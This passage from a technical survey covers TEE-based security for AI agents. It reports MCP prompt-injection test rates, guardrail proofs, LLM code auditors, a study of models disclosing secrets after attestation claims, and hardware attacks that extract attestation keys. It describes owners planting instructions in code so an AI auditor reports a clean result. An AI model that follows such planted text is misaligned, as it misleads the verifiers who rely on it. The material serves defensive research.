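- The agent's software labels every prompt that comes from a server.
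- Data can move from one server to another only if the user agrees.

"Attest" means something different in AttestMCP than in confidential computing. An AttestMCP certificate identifies who registered a server. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue it after checking that the applicant controls an internet domain or a software-package account. AttestMCP uses no TEE and doesn't measure the code that the server runs. If an attacker takes over the server, the certificate remains valid until somebody notices and revokes it.

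Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers, using three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 scenarios from two existing collections and wrote 137 to target weaknesses specific to MCP. The attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with ordinary MCP, 26.4% with equivalent tools connected without MCP, and 12.4% with AttestMCP. AttestMCP added 2.4 milliseconds to a typical message, or 8.3 milliseconds if the software had not yet checked the server's certificate.

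The improvement may be smaller in practice. For attacks that spread from one server to another, Maloyan and Namiot compared different levels of isolation:

| Isolation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers at all | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user before a transfer by default, but the reported success rate for these attacks is 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban on transfers. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why the figures match. If 31.7% is right for the default setting, the overall rate would be higher than 12.4%. If the tests used the complete ban, nearly four in ten tasks would fail for users of such a system.

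The results also assume that people read each approval request carefully, but many will click "Allow" out of habit. Nobody tried to attack AttestMCP itself. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from harmful text that a legitimate server had retrieved, which a certificate can't prevent.

A later proposal, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), separates a server's identity from permission to use its tools. The server publishes a document that identifies it, and the agent's software keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. The software must refuse a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network. This resembles Omega's policy check, but it runs in whatever environment the agent's software uses. Omega could combine the two approaches by keeping the list in its protected orchestrator and using certificates for servers that have no TEE.

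### Which parts of an agent each system covers

The sealed router that Xie and colleagues built extends protection to the connection with the model provider, but the provider still receives the prompt.

No system covers every layer of an agent.

| System | Input | Model | Memory | Tool calls | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Protected from the operator | Protected on the processor and GPU | Working memory, and an encrypted log on disk | Policy check before each call | Policy check, and shared memory within one virtual machine |
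| AgenTEE | Visible to the phone's operating system | Protected on the processor only | Working memory | Separate realms for apps, but no policy check | Attested channels on one device |
| CAEC | Not covered | Shared copy of the weights | Shared working memory | Not covered | Attested channels on one device |
| AttestMCP | Labels for prompts from servers | Not covered | Not covered | Certificates and user approval, without a TEE | Not covered |
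| Sealed router | Protected on the way to the provider | Not covered | Keeps none between requests | Protected on the way back to the agent | Not covered |

The evidence behind the table comes almost entirely from the people who built the systems. The survey by Forough and colleagues reviews several of them, but it isn't an independent assessment of CAEC, because two of its three authors worked on that system. All three worked on AgenTEE. Other researchers could repeat the CAEC and AgenTEE tests on the same inexpensive board, using the test materials the developers have published. Repeating the Omega tests would take an AMD server with an H100.

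Stored memory is the largest gap within a single agent. Omega saves an agent's state as an encrypted log entry with a number from a trusted counter, so it can detect when an operator restores an old copy. Bodea and colleagues describe this mechanism but report no test of an attempt to roll the log back. A log is also a poor substitute for a searchable document store. An agent that needs such a store must either load it into protected memory or send queries to an outside service and reveal what it is looking for.

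Freshness is only partly solved. Omega uses nonces and AttestMCP rejects messages older than 30 seconds, but Omega still relies on measurements of the agent and model taken when they were loaded. In AgenTEE, companies check a realm before sending it their secrets, but the design sets no time for checking again.

Long chains of delegation are even harder to protect. Omega's orchestrator can supervise every agent in its own virtual machine, and CAEC lets the owners of two realms on one device check each other directly, but neither extends to a chain of agents in different companies' data centres. Forough and colleagues also analyse BlockA2A, a system for communication between agents, and conclude that no established framework yet combines such parts into end-to-end protection.

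## Experiments with agents and guardrails that show attestation evidence

Omega and AgenTEE mainly protect an agent from the machine it runs on. A customer who uses the agent over the internet may instead distrust its developer, who could advertise a safety filter and then switch it off to save money. The developer usually won't publish the agent because its prompts and code are trade secrets. In 2026, researchers tested whether attestation could settle such doubts, and what happens when a language model reads the attestation.

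### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how a developer can prove that a public guardrail handled an answer while keeping the agent private. The TEE measures the guardrail but not the agent:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside an open-source program f and loads f into a TEE, which hashes it to the measurement m.
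2. The developer then loads the private agent into f. It arrives after the measurement, so m does not depend on it.
3. f gives the agent only one route to a language model, a local proxy that passes every input, tool call and output through the guardrail.
4. When the agent answers question x with response r, the TEE signs m together with d = H(x, r).
5. The user computes m from the published source, recomputes d from the question and answer, and checks the signature.

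Removing the guardrail changes m, and editing the answer afterwards invalidates d. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification failed every time. These results show that the software was assembled correctly, but any working hash and signature would catch such changes.

The system was built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. The agent used GPT-5.1 as its model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

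| Step | With the TEE | Without | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.41 s | 15.96 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, factual test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Signing took another 0.1 seconds. The paper's headline overhead of 34% matches the average of the first two rows, while the average of all four is 30%. The times varied widely, and the paper does not state how many prompts the researchers timed. Loki takes 16 seconds without the TEE, which a user would notice more than the four seconds the TEE adds.

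The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary server the researchers considered adequate for OpenClaw. That is about $130 more a month. The TEE needs a larger machine because it has to hold a complete Linux system in memory, so the percentage increase would be smaller for a developer who already rents a large server.

The TEE was Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which relies on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation. Users therefore have to trust the infrastructure operator, which most TEEs are meant to make unnecessary. The language model and the Llama Guard classifier ran on outside services. The proof shows that f requested a safety verdict and applied the reply, but the user must still trust the service to have run the right classifier.

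### Why the proof does not show that an answer is safe

In the experiments, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki missed 19% of the false claims. An unsafe or false answer that these guardrails miss gets the same valid proof as any other answer.

A malicious developer can also exploit these errors. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can study a private copy, find harmful answers that the guardrail accepts, and design the agent to produce them. The researchers give the example of a financial-news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof.

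Another weakness is that the agent is unmeasured. If it can execute commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, but this would rule out agents with their own private tool code. Omega addresses the bypass risk by running its policy checks at a higher privilege level than its agents.

In the Telegram demonstration, the signed hash covered the answer but not the question. A developer could therefore take a harmless "No, don't do that" and present it, with its proof, as the reply to a different question. The full design prevents this by including the question, x, in the hash.

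The researchers warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. It is most useful against a developer who forgot the guardrail, misconfigured it or left it out to save money. It offers much less against a developer determined to deceive. Few users could judge a guardrail's quality themselves, so the researchers expect them to rely on guardrails that the wider community has tested.

### Auditing code that nobody may see

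A customer can't use the private agent's hash to check whether the agent itself contains a backdoor, because the customer has no source code from which to compute the hash of a trustworthy version. Allen and colleagues discuss a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE reads the private code and the TEE signs the model's assessment together with the code's hash.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes such a system. The owner keeps the code, and an auditor program with published source runs in a TEE that both sides trust. An outside verifier sends questions to the auditor, which can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor's language model finds answers by searching and reading the owner's files through MCP.

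Before the audit, the owner signs a list of the hashes of all the files, so that swapping a file later would be detected. The owner and the auditor then each keep a running hash of their requests and replies, built like the record in measured boot. This hash starts from the file list, so its final value can be used to check what the auditor read and in what order.

Restricting the answers also limits how much of the code the verifier can extract. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too little to recover a 256-bit key, but four sessions could in principle be enough, so the owner has to limit the number of sessions too.

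### How accurate was the auditor?

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science projects with published papers and code, treating the code as private. A second agent, acting for the verifier, broke five broad questions into 23 to 54 true-or-false questions per project. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits but gave the verifier the wrong paper for each project.

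| Question | Result with the right paper | Result with a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| Did the code produce the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

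The results in the first two rows are encouraging. Rowstron examined their five unexpected answers and judged them correct. For instance, one project lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper described. The auditor also found that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described query limits that the code did not yet have.

The last three questions concern only the code, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is right only if the total includes all 105 answers. The cryptography question is the closest of the five to a security audit, and it had the most changes, including four from "no" to "yes".

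Rowstron also gave Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to the same code and papers. Its answers differed from 11 of the auditor's, all on the last three questions. The auditor had reported insecure homemade cryptography in one project where the tool found a standard library. The auditor had also described another project as complete, but the tool found that the project's source files were empty. Both systems used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may make the same mistakes. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand, so the study provides no accuracy rate against verified answers.

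The prototype only emulated a TEE and sent the code it read to Google's model. A smaller model could run inside the TEE but would probably make more mistakes. A frontier model running on confidential GPUs could protect the code without the extra mistakes, if its provider offered this.

### Code written to fool the auditor

The owner can plant instructions in the code that tell the auditor to report a clean result. Rowstron accepts that the design can't prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files, and attestation doesn't detect it either.

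The design relies on deterrence instead. The owner has to sign a transcript hash that covers the planted text, which leaves evidence of the attempt. But only the owner can decrypt the full audit log, so a suspicious verifier may need a court order or a contract to see it. None of the reported tests involved planted instructions.

Bicakci proposes a partial defence for a system in which a language model scores grant applications. Before the model reads an application, software removes hidden text and records anything that looks like an instruction. Bicakci does not test the proposal experimentally. It would also help less with source code, where a planted comment can be visible and look like any other. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliably these audits would catch code written to pass them while concealing a backdoor.

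### Linking the audit to the running agent

An agent's owner could show the auditor clean code and run something else. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) lets a customer detect this using two certificates. One TEE compiles the source code and certifies that source with hash h_S produces a program with measurement m_B. Another TEE audits the source and certifies h_S together with the audit's settings and verdict. The customer then attests the running agent, receives its measurement m, and checks that m = m_B and that both certificates contain the same h_S and build settings.

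The customer now knows that the running program came from the audited source, without seeing the program or the source. The compiler and audit tools must be open to inspection; otherwise the customer has to trust whoever supplied them. A model's weights don't need compiling, so an auditor could run a prompt-injection benchmark on them and certify that the weights with a given hash received a given score.

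Imamura's prototype is much simpler. It ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes, inside Intel SGX and produced an audit certificate. It did not use a language model or test the whole chain.

A developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura advises customers to specify which audit they require, but a language model may give different answers to the same audit. Suppose it wrongly passes a flawed agent one time in five, independently on each run. The chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

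1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 67% after five attempts. The certificate the customer receives would still be genuine. To avoid this, customers could commission the audit themselves, as in Rowstron's design, or demand a public record of every attempt.

Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the audit, because someone with physical access to the machine might be able to extract its signing key and forge certificates.

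### Showing attestation to a model

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it to the buyer, who could then use it without paying. In a proposed solution called an "NDAI zone", an agent for each side negotiates inside a TEE. The program releases the deal if the agents agree and deletes the conversation if they don't. In theory, this lets the inventor's agent disclose everything.

Language models don't necessarily behave that way. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these rules. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) suspected that the models could not tell whether the protection was real. They ran a simpler experiment to test how models respond to evidence of protection.

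Each of ten models played the inventor's agent and answered a buyer's request for full technical details. In two conditions, the prompt described the agent as either outside a TEE, where its messages might leak, or inside one. In two others, the prompt described the agent as inside a TEE and required it to call a verification tool, which reported that attestation had passed in one condition and failed in the other. With ten models, four conditions, ten inventions and five runs of each combination, the experiment had 2,000 planned runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

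| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
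| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **All models** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

An unsupported claim that there was a TEE raised disclosure by nearly half on average. After a failed attestation, every model disclosed less than when it was told there was no TEE. After a passing attestation, seven models disclosed more than they had after the unsupported claim, and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

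The second half of that conclusion needs some care because the prompts in the tool conditions also included an instruction to take the result into account before replying, which may itself have made some models cautious. The last two columns are the cleanest comparison, since their prompts were identical and only the tool's result differed. In those columns, all ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure.

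An inventor might worry more about GPT-5.2, which disclosed a good deal even after attestation failed. However, the scores measure what a model reveals, which Bottazzi and Park acknowledge may not reflect its assessment of security. Another limitation is that Claude Opus 4.6 was both a participant and the judge.

### Can a model verify its own environment?

No model in the experiment ran in a TEE, and the tool returned prepared text. Bottazzi and Park consider this a fair test because a model receives evidence only as text in its context. They add that in a real NDAI zone, outsiders couldn't read the replies to score them.

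The same fact means that a model cannot verify the hardware beneath it. Its output depends on its weights W and its context c. An operator can run the same model on an ordinary server and insert a false message that attestation has passed. If the two contexts are identical, then

P(reply | W, c_genuine) = P(reply | W, c_fake).

Training cannot make a model distinguish two situations in which it receives identical input. Showing it the full signed report would not solve the problem, because the operator could copy a genuine report from another machine. The operator may also control any program the model calls to check the report.

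Bottazzi and Park suggest studying the models' internal representations, fine-tuning the models, or presenting the evidence better. These changes might make models respond more consistently to a passing attestation, but a model that trusts the tool more is also easier to deceive with a false pass.

The check therefore has to happen outside the model, before the model receives any secrets. The inventor's computer can verify the TEE and release the description of the invention only if attestation passes, as the company's key service does with the database password. An operator who fakes the environment may still get the model to cooperate, but the model won't have the description.

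## Attacks that have broken the hardware protection

The inventor's computer and the company's key service both wait for a signature that only a genuine chip should be able to make. In October 2025, researchers showed they could make such signatures for an unprotected machine, using a signing key they had extracted from a fully updated Intel server with equipment that cost under $1,000. This attack, TEE.fail, is one of four since December 2024 that broke TEEs through a server's memory modules, while other attacks need only software.

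### Attacks through the memory modules

A TEE encrypts data before they leave the processor for main memory, but the memory addresses are usually left unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used those addresses to work out a protected program's pattern of memory accesses. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that the equipment for this attack cost about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a specialised laboratory could mount such attacks.

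The BadRAM attack, from 2024, cost about $10 to carry out. Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size for the processor to read. If that chip overstates the size, two different addresses can lead to the same memory cell. The attacker can then use one address to reach memory that the processor protects only at the other. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that brief, one-time access to the module was enough to break attestation on AMD SEV-SNP. Kaspersky notes that the attacker can do the rest remotely, and that on some modules even the first step may not require physical access.

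The attack was less effective against Intel's processors, where it revealed only the pattern of writes, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. De Meulemeester and Wilke list TDX and the server version of SGX among the platforms that check for duplicate addresses. AMD added a similar check through firmware updates for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors.

Battering RAM got around these checks in 2025. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its slot, to create the duplicate addresses while the server is running. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues in Birmingham, the interposer costs less than €50 and the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory.

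WireTap and TEE.fail came from another group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Their interposers record memory traffic without changing it. WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and recorded its signals on outdated test equipment. The interposer captures only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the attacker must also control the host's operating system, as an infrastructure operator already does, to place the target data on that channel.

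| Attack | Equipment | Main result | Vendor's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Altered memory module, about $10 | Broke attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Active interposer, under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; also works on AMD servers | None for the affected Intel chips; an optional integrity mode on newer ones |
| WireTap, 2025 | Listening interposer | Exposed SGX attestation keys | None |
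| TEE.fail, 2025 | Listening interposer, under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key that covers SGX and TDX; extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | None |

### Encryption that repeats itself

Nobody broke the cipher in these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the fact that current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. If P is a block of data, a its address and K the key, the processor stores

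C = E_K(a, P).

The same data at the same address therefore produce the same ciphertext as long as K stays the same. Counter-mode encryption avoids this by adding a version number that changes with every write.

Suppose an agent runtime stores a flag at a fixed address and sets it to 1 when a person has approved a payment and 0 otherwise. An attacker monitoring the memory bus sees one ciphertext for each value. They can't decrypt either, but once they learn of one approval from another source, they can tell which ciphertext means "approved" and read the flag from then on.

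Signing programs are an especially good target because many of them look up values in a small table, in an order that depends on the secret key. An attacker listening to the bus can work out the key by recognising which entries recur. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the key is, which defeats timing attacks but not this one, because the values still appear on the bus.

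Intel's older SGX for desktop computers changed the ciphertext on every write and detected replayed data. Intel dropped both protections when it moved SGX to servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, this raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. With 64 counters packed into each 64-byte line, 1 TB of memory would need 16 GB for the counters, plus space for any tree to protect them. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggest strong cryptography in their slides, but say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. They also suggest building the memory into the processor's package, which limits its size and prevents customers from adding more.

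AMD's newest processors include a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. This defends against software that compares ciphertexts, but a device attached to the memory bus can still read them. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these processors.

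Intel recommends its integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against duplicate addresses. The mode detects changes to memory, so it is relevant to Battering RAM, but it can't detect an interposer that only listens, because listening doesn't change memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption engine with a microcode update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

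### What a stolen attestation key allows

On Intel servers, a small program signed by Intel holds the machine's certification key, and both SGX and TDX reports ultimately depend on that key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and forge reports with any contents.

With the stolen authority, an attacker can deceive the company's key service. The attacker's laptop generates a key pair with public key P and receives the nonce n. It writes a report containing the agent's measurement m, an acceptable firmware version v and the hash H(n ‖ P), then signs it with the stolen authority. The attacker can copy m from any genuine report because m is not secret. The service sends the database password to the laptop, which has no TEE, because the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, the measurement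 is correct and the connection ends at the right key.

A stolen attestation key is a bigger problem than a stolen password, because changing the password doesn't lock out a thief who can use the key to request the new one. The same key works against every other relying party that accepts this Intel machine's reports, including companies that have never rented the machine. It also allows the attacker to run a false copy of the support agent and receive its customers' messages.

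An attacker who can forge the processor's report can also defeat the combined check for confidential GPUs without breaking the GPU. That check relies on measured software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU's report came from the attached GPU. If the processor's report is forged, no such software ever ran, and the GPU's report can come from a real GPU in another building. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs inside TDX. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran an LLM application with no TEE protection.

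They also showed that protecting the attestation key would not be enough. The Secret blockchain network keeps its single master key inside SGX on every machine that validates transactions. The researchers took one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without Intel's certification key. A company that gives fifty copies of an agent the same long-term secret has the same weakness, because one compromised server exposes all fifty.

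### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside the threat model. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the newer attack of that name doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm responded similarly about CCA after learning of Battering RAM.

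The vendors made this exclusion before the attacks. Intel points to a 2021 document that already described the limits of its memory encryption. But the processor's access checks keep other software out of a TEE's memory, so encrypting that memory makes most sense as a defence against someone with physical access to the hardware. Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who has that access.

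At a large cloud provider, an outsider would have to enter a guarded building, find the right server, fit the device and control the host's software. Excluding such physical attacks matters little to a customer who mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a remote administrator, but it matters more to one who wants protection from the provider itself, because the provider's staff can open any server. KU Leuven names maintenance workers and government surveillance as realistic routes for an attack.

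Even an honest provider can't fully protect its customers, because an attacker can buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a machine in the provider's data centre. To prevent this, the key service must check which machine signed the report and accept only machines it knows are in a secure place. Intel suggests that data centre owners identify the platform certificates they hold so that customers can make this check. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related remedy, in which both the chip manufacturer and another organisation endorse a machine. All such schemes again require some trust in the machine's owner.

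The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is much harder to defend for a small hosting firm, where one person may run the hypervisor and also have the key to the server room. Some blockchain networks let anyone join who presents a valid attestation, so they need protection from operators who attack their own hardware, which the vendors' threat model leaves out. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, processes millions of dollars in value a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

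A phone that protects a company's model from the phone's owner has the same problem. The published interposers fit the removable memory modules in servers, and a phone's soldered memory is harder to reach. TZ-LLM leaves physical attacks to future hardware such as Arm CCA. But if Red Hot Cyber's account of Arm's position is right, CCA's guarantee doesn't cover attacks by an owner who has physical access to the phone.

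### Attacks by software alone

Vendors can't exclude a malicious hypervisor in the same way, because confidential virtual machines are meant to stop that attacker. The hypervisor can't read protected memory directly, but it still schedules the virtual machine, delivers its interrupts and shares the processor's caches with it.

The oldest leaks come from the operating system's control over memory. An operating system can make a page of memory unavailable to an SGX enclave and note when the enclave next tries to access it. If a program reads one page for "yes" and another for "no", the operating system can tell which it chose. Caches also leak information through timing, because data takes longer to read after another program has recently pushed it out of the cache. The security blog Unmitigated Risk dates the first such attacks on SGX to 2017. A year later, the Foreshadow attack read arbitrary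 SGX memory.

The move to whole virtual machines did not end the problem. The blog's history of attacks includes the following cases:

| Attack or flaw | Year | Target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP | First software attack to defeat its integrity protection |
| TDXdown | 2024 | Intel TDX | Stepped through a protected machine one instruction at a time and counted the instructions |
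| HyperTheft | 2024 | Encrypted memory in TEEs | Extracted a model's weights by observing ciphertexts |
| CVE-2024-56161 | 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | A weak hash let an attacker load malicious microcode |
| StackWarp | 2026 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors | Manipulated the stack pointer, which controls where a program keeps its current working data |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on checking where confidential virtual machines run, cites two more attacks. Heckler used malicious interrupts against confidential virtual machines. Heracles was a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker could influence some of the data that the processor encrypted.

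These attacks differ greatly in difficulty, and vendors can fix some of them with firmware. The most serious attacks for an agent alter a virtual machine's execution. If an operator can change a program's working data at the right moment, a correctly measured policy engine might approve a payment that its rules forbid. Attestation would not reveal this because the measurement was taken at launch.

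### Reading a prompt while the model reads it

In 2026, researchers from UC San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google presented TDXRay, which reconstructed a user's prompts word for word from an LLM running in a TDX virtual machine. The leak came from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The researchers did not break any cryptography, as Unmitigated Risk explains.

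A typical tokenizer turns text into numbers by looking them up in a large table, and words such as "invoice" and "merger" lead it to different parts of that table. The host can't read the table's protected copy, but it can tell which 64-byte blocks of memory the virtual machine has accessed. Since the tokenizer and its vocabulary are often public, the host can match the sequence of accesses to words.

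A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this leak, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor before the prompt reaches the GPU. The risk is greater for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent tokenizes every document, email and tool result that it gives to the model, including any passwords they contain. If the orchestrator adds credentials to a tool call after the policy check, as Omega could, they never enter the model's context and this leak doesn't expose them.

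A tokenizer could read its table in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text, but it would run more slowly. Developers would have to treat the agent's other text-processing code with the same care, such as the search index of its long-term memory, which reads different entries depending on the query.

### A flawed way to shield part of a model

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu recovered a protected model's weights even while assuming a perfect TEE.

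One attack targeted systems that keep only a small part of the work inside the TEE. In these systems, the developer secretly shuffles the model's weights and gives them to an ordinary GPU, which performs the large multiplications. The TEE stores the shuffled order and reorders the data passing through the model to match. To hide that order from the host, it adds a random mask m to the data before sending them to the GPU. When the result returns, the TEE subtracts the mask's effect, mW, where W is the weight matrix.

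Calculating mW for a fresh mask means doing the large multiplication inside the TEE, which is what the design was supposed to avoid. For LLaMA-3 8B, the wait for a first token was 187 seconds with fresh masks. The faster alternative is to prepare K masks in advance, n₁ to n_K, store their effects, and mix them with new random coefficients each time:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

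Building every mask from the same K vectors cuts the wait to 3.61 seconds and the memory needed per layer from 224 MB to about 0.7 MB. The masks look random, but in the main tests K was 10, while each mask had 14,336 entries. After seeing little more than ten masks, an attacker knows every direction in which a mask can point. The attacker can then remove the part of each later message that lies in those directions, and what remains reveals the shuffle.

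Recovering one layer's secret shuffle took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers of the smaller model one after another would take more than three hours, but Saini and colleagues used a single processor thread and expect that an attacker could be faster. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a mathematics benchmark, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the shielded version, because it no longer needed the TEE.

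Using more masks didn't stop the attack, because the attack time grew only in proportion to the number of masks, K, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory could store at most about 56 masks per layer. Mixing a random selection of the masks each time only meant that the attacker had to collect more messages.

A second attack broke the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP, two systems that verify an untrusted GPU's work by hiding test inputs with known outputs among the real data. Both systems build these tests from a small fixed set, so an attacker can recognise them, return the correct outputs and falsify everything else. The attacker could then change an agent's tool call while the model's arithmetic still passed every check.

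Saini and colleagues simulated the protocols instead of attacking a product in use. Their first attack applies to versions that prepare masks in advance, which they argue designers are likely to choose for large models because generating fresh masks is too slow. Better chip isolation would not fix the weakness, which lies in the mathematics of the masking. Systems such as TZ-LLM and FlexServe avoid the problem by bringing the NPU inside the protected area, where it can work on the real weights without masks.

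### Leftover data and untested NPUs

The security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals in January 2024. Some GPUs did not clear their fast local memory between programs, so one user could recover another's conversation without an interposer or a hostile hypervisor. These GPUs had no confidential mode. An NPU's scratchpad holds the same sort of plaintext data, which is why ASGARD resets the NPU at every handover and sNPU marks each line of the scratchpad with its owner's status.

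Whether these precautions would withstand a determined attacker is largely unknown. TEE.fail, TDXRay and StackWarp all targeted server processors, which researchers can buy or rent and have studied for years. Some of the NPU designs exist only in simulation, and their designers excluded side channels. The teams that built prototypes on real chips mostly measured speed. So few tests cannot show that these systems are safe, and customers would learn more from an outside team spending a year attacking one of them than from another benchmark.

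Saini and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred secrets from memory access patterns and power consumption, and an NPU produces both. Another concern is that TZ-LLM lets the normal world see how long each secure job takes. ASGARD considers extracting weights with false interrupts difficult, but Heckler had already used malicious interrupts against confidential virtual machines in 2024. NPU drivers are also a likely target because of their size, especially in designs that move them into the TCB.

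### Patches, revocation and permanent keys

The usual response to a flaw is to install a patch and reject machines that lack it. This worked for BadRAM. The approach depends on relying parties enforcing the new minimum version. They may hesitate because a strict rule can shut down their own service until the provider has updated every server. Unmitigated Risk reports that in 2022, vulnerable SGX platforms kept their trusted status for months after a flaw was disclosed.

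Patching also assumes that an old machine can't pretend to be updated. AMD designed SEV-SNP's signing keys with this in mind. Each chip has a secret root seed, from which it calculates a chain of values, in simplified form:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, s_{i−1} = H(s_i).

Firmware with security version i receives a key derived from s_i. It can calculate the values for older versions by hashing, but not those for newer versions, because a hash can't be reversed. An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore forge reports for version 5 and below. The key service then rejects these forgeries by requiring version 6.

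The scheme fails if someone obtains s₂₅₅. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it using only software on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host, including its stored firmware, which an administrator can often change remotely. They first exploited a flaw in how the chip's permanent start-up code decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the chip's secrets against reading but not properly against writing, which was enough to recover the seed.

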